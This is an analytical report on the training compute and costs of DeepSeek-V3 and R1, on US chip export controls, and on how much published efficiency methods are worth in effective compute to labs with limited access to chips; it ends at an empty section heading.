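# How Much Compute Open Efficiency Software Is Worth to Export-Restricted AI Labs

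## Restricted chips, published software and the idea of effective compute

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which of these chips companies may sell to China, to slow the development of advanced AI there. Over the same period, laboratories in China and elsewhere have published code and methods that let each chip do more training or more serving (running a finished model for users). The best-known publisher is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in late 2024 released DeepSeek-V3, a language model with a reported training cost of about $5.6 million.

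Export rules limit the chips a lab can get, and published software lets it do more with the chips it has. Comparing the two effects requires a common unit, usually compute, which is the amount of arithmetic a job uses.

### What a chip supplies

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's arithmetic speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second, which depends on the number format. Most training has used 16-bit formats. An 8-bit format takes half the space and can in theory run twice as fast, with some loss of accuracy.

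A chip's arithmetic speed helps only if data arrives fast enough. The size of its memory, which holds the model and its intermediate results, limits how much of a model fits on one chip. The memory's bandwidth (bytes per second) limits how fast the arithmetic units receive data. Large models occupy many chips at once, so speed also depends on the interconnect, the links between chips. In DeepSeek's cluster, the eight GPUs in each server exchanged data over Nvidia's NVLink at 160 gigabytes per second, while traffic between servers ran over InfiniBand, a networking standard, at 50 gigabytes per second. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

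A chip rarely works at its peak speed. Utilization is the share of that peak that a training or serving job achieves, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, whatever its utilization. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second could do 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, but at 40 percent utilization it does 1.44 × 10^18. The peak itself overstates sustained speed, because Nvidia calculates it from a boost clock speed that the chip can hold only for a limited time.

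### The export rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule in October 2022. It covered only chips with both a combined input and output bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000, about the same as Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of that generation.

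The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by making chips that failed one of them. It released the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, using essentially the same silicon as the barred A100 and H100 but with slower links to other chips. (The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI.) DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so its engineers had nearly the full arithmetic speed of an unrestricted cluster but slower communication between chips.

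A revised rule in 2023 also barred the A800 and H800. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the January 2025 version no longer has the bandwidth condition. Its strictest tier covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP above 1,600 and high enough performance per square millimetre. Regulations in 2024 had extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The H20 and two lesser products were the fastest it could still export. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

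The limits on the H20 were far more severe than those on the H800. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's best chip, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a newer relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, so an H200 has between six and seven times the TPP of an H20. These ratios compare peak arithmetic and leave out memory size and bandwidth.

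In January 2026, BIS turned the announcement into a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications for the H200 and similar chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to US customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25 percent tariff applied to chips that passed through the United States on the way.

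Few of these chips reached Chinese data centres, partly because Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to buy domestic processors. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in July as negligible. The first H200s under case-by-case Chinese import licences arrived in August, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them. Financial Express reported that several large Chinese internet companies had by then obtained about 10,000 H200s each,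 and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Washington never approved sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

Chinese firms can get around rules on shipment by renting chips. Some rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give companies headquartered in China, or in the other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, by the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets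 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 would exceed the limit nearly three times over. Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, though the bill had not yet passed.

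The term "restricted chip" covers both the reduced versions, such as the H800 and H20, and the chips that the rules keep out of China altogether. Chinese chips can partly replace them. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip in their comparison. But they put the production capacity of Chinese makers such as Huawei at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and expect it to fall to 2.2 percent by 2027. The chip shortage is therefore likely to outlast any single change in the American rules.

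### The published software

Efficiency software means published code and methods that get more training or serving out of the same chips. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explained how the company built and trained the model, and in February 2025 DeepSeek released working code for several parts of its system.

Much of this work follows from the decision to make V3 a mixture of experts, a model in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a small part of the parameters, the numbers learned in training. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the experts (the sub-networks to which tokens are routed) sit on different chips, so tokens must constantly travel between chips over the links that Nvidia had slowed to make the H800 exportable. DeepSeek's engineers found that, without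 countermeasures, communication took about as long as computation.

| Item | Published | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | V3 report | Keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens while the model generates text, which saves memory |
| Mixture of experts with load balancing | V3 report | Sends each token through few parameters, and steers tokens away from overloaded experts by adjusting a small bias after every training step |
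| Multi-token prediction | V3 report | Trains the model to predict more than one token ahead, so that each training token teaches it more; can also speed up generation |
| FP8 training | V3 report | Does most of the matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers |
| DualPipe | V3 report; code in February 2025 | Schedules training so that chips compute while they exchange data, which hides most of the communication time |
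| FlashMLA | February 2025 | Runs MLA quickly on Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, chiefly for serving |
| DeepEP | February 2025 | Moves tokens between the chips that hold different experts, in training and serving |
| EPLB | February 2025 | Copies the busiest experts and spreads the copies over chips so that no chip holds up the others |
| 3FS | February 2025 | Stores data across many machines and feeds it to the chips fast enough that they do not wait |

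These techniques improve efficiency in different ways. A mixture of experts reduces the FLOP per token. DualPipe and DeepEP don't change the number of FLOP but raise utilization, so the same arithmetic takes fewer GPU-hours. FP8 also leaves the count roughly unchanged but makes each operation faster. MLA mostly reduces memory use, which matters more for serving than for training.

Token routing shows how closely some of the software fits the hardware. In DeepSeek's cluster, InfiniBand has less than a third of NVLink's bandwidth, so the engineers sent each token to at most four servers and used NVLink to pass it to the right chip inside each one. The best limit might differ on a cluster with other link speeds, so a laboratory that adopts the code may not get the same gain.

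### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers measure the benefit of such software by comparing how much compute the older and newer methods need to reach the same level of capability. If the older method A needs compute C_A and the newer method B needs C_B, then the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of B over A is *f* = C_A / C_B.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain, *f*. If method A needs 3 million GPU-hours to reach a certain test score and method B needs 1 million, *f* is 3. A laboratory that owns 2 million GPU-hours and uses B then has an effective compute of 6 million GPU-hours, which is what a rival still using A would need to keep up. The software is worth 4 million GPU-hours to that laboratory, provided it would otherwise have used A.

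The approach goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown. They counted how many FLOP later designs needed to match the accuracy that the image classifier AlexNet reached in 2012, and found that the number had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. They then multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain over those years, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

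Hernandez and Brown counted FLOP, and they noted that their figure leaves out gains from lower-precision arithmetic, better utilization and better kernels (the low-level routines that run on the chip). FP8, DualPipe, DeepEP and FlashMLA all fall into those categories, so a CEG in FLOP would leave out almost all of their benefit. Restricted laboratories are short of chips, so they care about GPU-hours. The gain in GPU-hours is the gain in FLOP multiplied by the proportional increase in FLOP that each chip delivers per hour. If a new model design needs half the FLOP, and new communication code lifts utilization from 30 to 45 percent, the gain is 2 in FLOP and 2 × 1.5 = 3 in GPU-hours. An estimate that does not state its unit can therefore be wrong by the full gain from the systems software.

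The choice of baseline matters at least as much. EfficientNet, the most efficient of the image classifiers that Hernandez and Brown examined, has a 44-fold efficiency gain over AlexNet at the same accuracy, but only a 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet, a design from the years between. A laboratory already using ShuffleNet therefore gained only a factor of 1.8 from EfficientNet's publication. The measured gain also depends on how long the baseline was trained. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30 instead of 44.

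Whether two models match also depends on the benchmark. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed all other models that did not use long chains of reasoning on mathematics benchmarks, but trailed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge in English. An efficiency gain estimated from the mathematics scores would therefore be larger than one estimated from SimpleQA. Developers may also tune a model to a benchmark. A post in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, warned that estimates based only on benchmarks would then overstate progress, though probably by a modest amount.

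The value of *f* can also depend on the amount of compute. The definition compares B at C/*f* with A at C, but a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips runs B at the full C and wants to know how much compute A would need to match it. The two comparisons give the same *f* only if the gain is constant, and some methods gain more as compute grows.

The definition is weakest when a model has learned from the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The Epoch AI post gives the example of DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train. If the two models are treated as roughly equal, the gain is about 33-fold. But nobody could have trained DistilBERT without first training BERT, and training both took 1.03 times as much compute as training BERT alone, so anyone starting from nothing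 would have saved no compute.

DeepSeek trained V3 partly in this way, distilling reasoning ability from its own R1 series of models during the last stage of training. The GPU-hours it published cover only the official training of V3. When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's GPU-hours include none of the compute that went into the teacher. An *f* calculated from those GPU-hours then combines the value of better methods, which a laboratory can keep using on any chips it gets, with the value of access to another company's model.

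## How DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million was calculated and what it implies

DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The result is a final-run cost, which covers only the training run that produced the released model. It excludes research compute, the chip time used for earlier experiments. The rental price is a convention, but outsiders can check the GPU-hours against the model's size and the amount of text it processed.

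### The hours and the rent

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the run into three stages.

| Stage | What happens | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | Further training lets the model handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
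| Post-training | Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning teach the model to act as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training accounts for 2,664,000 GPU-hours, 96 percent of the total, so the total's accuracy depends mostly on that figure. It equals the rate DeepSeek published with it, 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, multiplied by the 14.8 trillion tokens in the training run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, reports a more precise speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on the cluster of 2,048 H800s. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours.

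The match is so close that the published total seems to have been calculated from a steady training speed and the number of tokens, with little or nothing added for interruptions. DeepSeek said that the run was stable and never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. But Zhao and colleagues list dropped network links and crashed servers as common problems in large training jobs, so the run probably occupied the cluster for somewhat longer than the published total implies.

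Every ten-cent change in the hourly rent per GPU changes the total by about $280,000. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, put the cost of a GPU at $10,000 a year, most of it for hardware. That is about $1.14 an hour, which would lower V3's total to $3.2 million. He added that full operating costs might raise his figure by 50 to 100 percent. That gives $1.71 to $2.28 an hour, a range that includes DeepSeek's $2, and a total between $4.8 million and $6.4 million. At $4 an hour, the same run would cost $11.2 million.

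None of this changes the number of GPU-hours, which matters more to a lab under export controls. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the bans on chip shipments, never money.

### Checking the hours from outside

Researchers usually estimate the compute of a training run with a simple rule:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture of experts, N counts only the active parameters, as it does in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training data.

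For V3, the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by 2.664 million GPU-hours and by 3,600 seconds gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H800.

Nvidia lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Judging by the utilization figures that Zhao and colleagues published, the H800 has the same 16-bit peak. V3's training therefore ran at about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. Because DeepSeek kept some operations in 16-bit, the maximum speed for this training run is somewhere between the two peaks.

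These percentages are the best reason to believe DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours. If the reported total were far too low, the implied speed per chip would be implausibly high. At full 8-bit speed, the run would have needed only about 460,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times that.

Zhao and colleagues measured a slightly higher speed, 385 trillion FLOP per second or 39 percent of the 16-bit peak. The difference arises because the rule of six omits the token-by-token comparisons in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. With those comparisons included, V3 needs about 250 billion FLOP per token instead of 222 billion, and pre-training takes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

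After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, some people accused the company of hiding the true cost. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter found the accusations implausible. It recalculated the GPU hours from the published rate, estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and arrived at a utilization of about 23 percent. The 23 percent is based on the version of the H800 that plugs into an ordinary server slot, which has an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Zhao and colleagues describe the faster SXM version, and using its peak instead lowers the figure to the 17 percent above.

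The correction strengthens his argument. He thought the hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and he attributed the low utilization to traffic between chips. Sending every token to its experts over InfiniBand would have taken more than 11 days in the forward pass alone. With the return trip and the backward pass, communication could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run if DeepSeek's engineers had not overlapped it with computation and kept much of it inside the servers.

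Press estimated V3's training compute from general scaling formulas. Using the model's dimensions and token count, he got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and called the agreement with DeepSeek's 2.8 million remarkably good. The agreement is partly luck. Press lowers his total by counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, where the rule of six counts two. He also raises it by assuming that most of the training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, a length that V3 reached only in the context extension.

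Press's formula gives about 247 billion FLOP per token if both operations are counted and sequences are 4,096 tokens long, the length Zhao and colleagues assumed. That is almost the same as DeepSeek's own figure. But at the speed Press assumed, 300 trillion FLOP per second, the work would take 3.4 million GPU-hours. His check therefore supports DeepSeek's operation count better than its GPU-hours, which depend on how fast the chips really ran.

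All of these checks take the number of training tokens from DeepSeek. Anyone can confirm the model's design from the released files, and the Epoch AI post did so, finding that about 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters belong to the experts among which the model chooses. But nobody outside the company can count the tokens, and if DeepSeek had trained on twice as many at the same speed, the hours would have doubled too. Still, 14.8 trillion tokens is ordinary for a model of this period. Meta used 15.6 trillion for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and Trinity Large, another mixture of experts, was trained on 17 trillion.

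### Where the 11-fold figure comes from

V3 is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier, in July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Its training took 30.84 million H100 hours, according to Meta's model card, which is reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page. That is 11.1 times V3's 2.788 million. Willison made this comparison in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* when the V3 report came out, and Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) later expressed it as a compute-equivalent gain of about 11 in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*.

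A ratio of GPU-hours reflects both how many operations each model needed and how many operations each chip performed per hour. Separating the two requires Llama's token count. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures are consistent, since 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.79 × 10^25. The split below is this report's own calculation from the two companies' published figures.

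| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| FLOP (6 × N × D) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million (pre-training) | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| FLOP per second per chip | 3.43 × 10^14 | 3.41 × 10^14 | 1.0 |

(The hours give 11.6 here instead of 11.1 because the table leaves out V3's context extension and post-training.)

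An H800 training V3 and an H100 training Llama did almost exactly the same amount of arithmetic per hour, so nearly all of the gap comes from the number of operations per token. V3 has more total parameters than Llama, but it uses far fewer of them for each token.

The exact split between fewer operations and chip speed depends on how one counts operations. Zhao and colleagues put Llama at 2,448 billion FLOP per token and V3 at 250 billion. On those figures, Llama needed 10.3 times as many operations, and the H800s were 12 percent faster than the H100s. If the count covers the whole attention matrix, including the half that a next-token predictor ignores, V3 needed about 280 billion and Llama, by Nvidia's count, about 2,650 billion. Llama then needed 10.0 times as many operations, and the H800s were 16 percent faster. Under each of these conventions, fewer operations account for a factor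 of 10 or more, and chip speed accounts for a factor of at most 1.16.

Equal speed was still an achievement, because V3 needed heavy traffic between chips and the H800's NVLink bandwidth was 400 gigabytes per second, against the H100's 900. DeepSeek's communication software and its use of 8-bit arithmetic compensated for the lower bandwidth. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent of the 16-bit peak, and DeepSeek reported 39 to 44 percent. But DeepSeek mostly used the faster 8-bit format, so the format's advantage largely offset what V3 lost to communication and other overheads.

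Most of the 11-fold gap comes from the model's design, which any laboratory can copy from the report. The communication code contributes to the row of the table where the ratio is 1.0, but it is still valuable, because without it the H800s would have fallen well behind. Finding out how far behind requires measurements of V3's own training with and without each component, because the comparison with Llama cannot show this.

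### How well the 11-fold figure holds up

Meta and DeepSeek may not have counted their hours in the same way. Each H100 ran at 400 trillion FLOP per second in the 16,384-chip configuration that Meta used for ordinary-length sequences, but the average over the 30.84 million hours was only about 341 trillion. Stoppages probably explain some of the difference. Meta's engineers attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. If Llama had run without a pause at 400 trillion FLOP per second, it would have needed 26.4 million hours, or 9.9 times V3's pre-training hours, which seem to include no allowance for stoppages.

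#### The dense baseline

The choice of a dense model as the baseline makes a larger difference. Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, and Llama 405B was well tuned for that design. Meta's experiments on smaller models suggested that the best use of the budget was a 402-billion-parameter model trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what it built. So the 11-fold ratio is a fair estimate of what a lab using dense models could save by switching, but it overstates the gain for a lab that had already switched.

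Sanderson and colleagues cite the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, as more reliable evidence of what this design contributes. It trained about seven times faster than a dense model with the same number of FLOP per token. They also cite a smaller DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, which performed about as well as Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain.

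For DeepSeek itself, the natural baseline is its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, which was already a mixture of experts. V2 has 21 billion active parameters and needs 155 billion FLOP per token. V3 needs 250 billion, 1.6 times as many. Anyone already using the published V2 design would have saved no operations by moving to V3, so any gain would have had to come from a better model or a faster run.

Llama is also an imperfect stand-in for the best methods in use at the time. The Epoch AI post put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. That was a best guess from comparing model performance, since those laboratories publish little about how they train. If the guess is right, V3 did not have an 11-fold advantage over them.

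#### Matching on benchmarks

The only evidence that V3 and Llama are equally capable is the test scores each company published for its own models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and GPQA has difficult science questions written by specialists. The table also includes Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's smaller dense model.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B |
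|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 73.3 | 66.4 |
| GPQA | 59.1 | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million | 7.0 million |

The 11-fold figure looks best supported on MMLU, where V3 and the 405B model score about the same. But the 405B model took 4.4 times as many GPU-hours as the 70B model to gain 2.6 points. On a line through those two models, one point corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. If differences in how the two companies ran the test shifted the gap between their scores by one point, the gain would be about 6-fold or 20-fold instead of 11-fold.

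This kind of reading can go badly wrong on GPQA, where V3 leads the 405B model by eight points and the 405B model leads the 70B model by only 4.4. If the same line is extended, Llama would need about 15 times the compute Meta used to match V3, which would imply a gain of more than 150-fold. Better model design is unlikely to explain a gain that large. Part of V3's lead probably comes from the distillation from R1, which DeepSeek found notably improved V3's reasoning.

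Using the 70B model as the baseline instead would introduce two errors, which work in opposite directions and are of unknown size. V3 beats the 70B model on all three tests, and the 70B model took 2.5 times as many GPU-hours. The Epoch AI post made a similar comparison with Llama 3 70B, which took about twice V3's compute and scored well below it, and attributed the difference to algorithmic progress. However, Meta deliberately trained its smaller models far longer than was efficient, to get the best model for a given cost of running it, so the 70B model overstates the compute the dense recipe needs at that level of capability. But the 70B model is also less capable than V3, and a dense model that matched V3 would have needed more compute than the 70B model did.

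#### Data and chips

V3 and Llama were also trained on different text. According to Meta, about half of Llama's tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent other languages. DeepSeek called its 14.8 trillion tokens high-quality and diverse, and Willison pointed out that it gave no further details about them. Data can matter as much as design. Meta's team credited Llama 3's improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better data and larger scale, since the architecture had barely changed. If DeepSeek had better data, some of the 11-fold gain came from the data, and a laboratory that copied only the published methods would not get that part. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cannot correct for this.

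Even token counts are not strictly comparable between models, because tokenizers, which split text into tokens, differ in how much text they put in each one. On a sample of English, Llama 3's tokenizer averaged 3.94 characters per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. That is about a quarter more text for the same number of training operations, a difference that multiplying parameters by tokens does not capture.

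V3 ran on chips with slower links than Llama's, so on H100s the same run would likely have taken fewer hours and the ratio to Llama would have been higher than 11. How much higher depends on how much of the communication delay DeepSeek's software had already hidden. A laboratory that can only get H800s would have to train the dense model on them too, and slow links also hinder dense training. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer of a large model across several chips, because it is inefficient over the H800's reduced NVLink, while Meta used it to train Llama 405B. A restricted laboratory would therefore probably have needed more than Meta's 30.84 million hours to train the same model.

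## What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that V3's $5.6 million cost figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. (An ablation removes or swaps one component of a system to measure what it contributes.) The figure also leaves out salaries, chip purchases, and the compute behind any other company's model that V3 may have learned from.

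Some items left out of the $5.6 million change the efficiency gain, *f*, while others show that the lab had more physical compute than its final run suggests. Salaries don't directly change *f* or the amount of physical compute, but they help explain where the gain came from.

### Research compute and failed runs

*DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an early 2025 post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes how laboratories prepare for a large run by training thousands of very small models, typically with one to seven billion parameters. They use the results to predict which ideas will work at full size, so that they spend little time on large models that fail. Lambert, who builds open language models at the research institute Ai2, estimated that the pre-training experiments for V3 used two to four times the compute that DeepSeek reported. That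 would be 5.6 million to 11.2 million GPU-hours, or $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour.

Lambert based the estimate on experience, without data from inside DeepSeek. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe for Ai2's Tülu 3, and a final-run figure would include only one of them.

Running around the clock, the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's disclosed cluster could have supplied about 10.5 million GPU-hours in the roughly seven months between the releases of V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December. The final run took 2.8 million, which leaves 7.7 million for everything else, or about 2.8 times as much. The lower part of Lambert's range would therefore fit on this cluster, while the upper part would need more chips or a longer development period.

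Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B leave out experiments, as V3's figure does. If both companies spent the same multiple of their final run on research, V3's gain stays 11-fold. Adding Lambert's range to V3's side alone would cut it to between 2.2-fold and 3.7-fold. In January 2025, many people distorted the comparison in the other direction by setting V3's $5.6 million against the total spending of American companies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave a fairer comparison in *DeepSeek Debates*. They put the training of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, and noted that Anthropic still needed to raise billions to pay for experiments, data and staff.

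A laboratory that copies V3 also needs less research compute, because it can skip most of the experiments that selected V3's methods. It still needs compute for its own final run and for adapting the recipe to its data and cluster. Patel and colleagues wrote that multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months, plus the GPU-hours for its tests. A laboratory that reads the published description avoids much of that work and compute. This saving is in addition to *f*, so the 11-fold figure does not include it.

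Failed runs are harder to estimate because companies rarely disclose them. DeepSeek described V3's run as stable, but its next major model, V4, had more trouble. The Chinese outlet 36Kr, in a report translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, said DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, around the time it was adapting its software to different chips. 36Kr attributed part of V4's delay to the move from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend line. The cost of a final run excludes failed runs, but they still use up GPU-hours that could have gone to useful work. A lab that has to change chip suppliers probably faces a higher risk of such failures.

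### Buying chips, paying staff and preparing data

Lambert used a market price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, buying 2,048 chips instead of renting them would cost about $61 million, or 11 times V3's reported cost, before servers, networking and electricity. Charging the whole purchase to V3 would also be wrong, since the run used the cluster for less than two months and the chips last for years.

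Ownership doesn't affect *f*, which compares GPU-hours with GPU-hours. It does affect how a laboratory should value the gain. Someone who can rent more chips at $2 an hour can replace a lost million GPU-hours for $2 million. A laboratory that owns a fixed stock, and cannot legally import more, has no such option. For that laboratory a threefold gain could be worth far more than the rental bill it saves. (Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres; Lambert said that he did not know whether it owned or rented.)

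Estimates of DeepSeek's payroll are rough. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought they could easily cost more than $10 million a year. Patel and colleagues put the staff at about 150 and reported what they called alleged offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. If every employee earned $1.3 million, the payroll would be about $195 million a year. Even $10 million exceeds the $5.6 million rental cost of V3's final run.

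A count of GPU-hours leaves out salaries, which paid for part of the efficiency, including DeepSeek's communication code. Lambert judged that only three to five other labs had implemented many of DeepSeek's optimizations well. A less experienced team with the same chips and published report may gain less, at least at first.

Data preparation uses compute too. A developer has to filter text, test different mixtures, and often generate examples with an existing model. DeepSeek did not report how much compute this took for V3. It also used its models to make training data for each other. The R1 series generated reasoning examples for V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team used the older V2.5 to write test cases for programming problems and V3 to rewrite R1's solutions in readable form. The cost of each model's final training run leaves out the compute that went into the models used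 to make its data.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further in reasoning. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not publish how much compute this training took. Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate, because the figure would reveal that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its public account suggested. Epoch AI used the training settings in DeepSeek's paper to estimate the cost at about $1 million.

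DeepSeek later published the total training cost in the supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*. The total has three parts, priced at the same $2 an hour as V3.

| Stage | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first version trained by reinforcement learning alone | 512 chips for 198 hours | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
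| Creating examples for supervised training | | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1 itself | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $0.08 million |
| Total | | 147,000 | $0.29 million |

R1's added training took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3. Epoch AI's estimate of that added training was more than three times too high. Its author had borrowed the number of problems per training step from an earlier DeepSeek paper and warned that this was the largest source of uncertainty. Outsiders can estimate the compute used in pre-training fairly closely from the model's size and token count, but the compute used in reinforcement learning depends on settings that developers often don't publish.

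The $0.29 million for R1 is also a final-run cost. It excludes V3's base model, on which R1 was built, and DeepSeek's pilot experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. V3 and R1 together took about 2.94 million GPU-hours, or $5.9 million. The new figure weakens the argument that DeepSeek kept quiet to hide a huge cluster, since 512 chips would have been enough. But outsiders have less to check the figure against than they had for V3.

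R1 also shows how comparing benchmark scores with training compute alone can overstate efficiency gains. It scored 71.5 on the GPQA science questions, against V3's 59.1, with 5 percent more training compute. But R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so part of the compute behind that gain is used each time someone asks a question. A laboratory short of chips has to count that compute as well.

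### SemiAnalysis's estimate of the whole fleet

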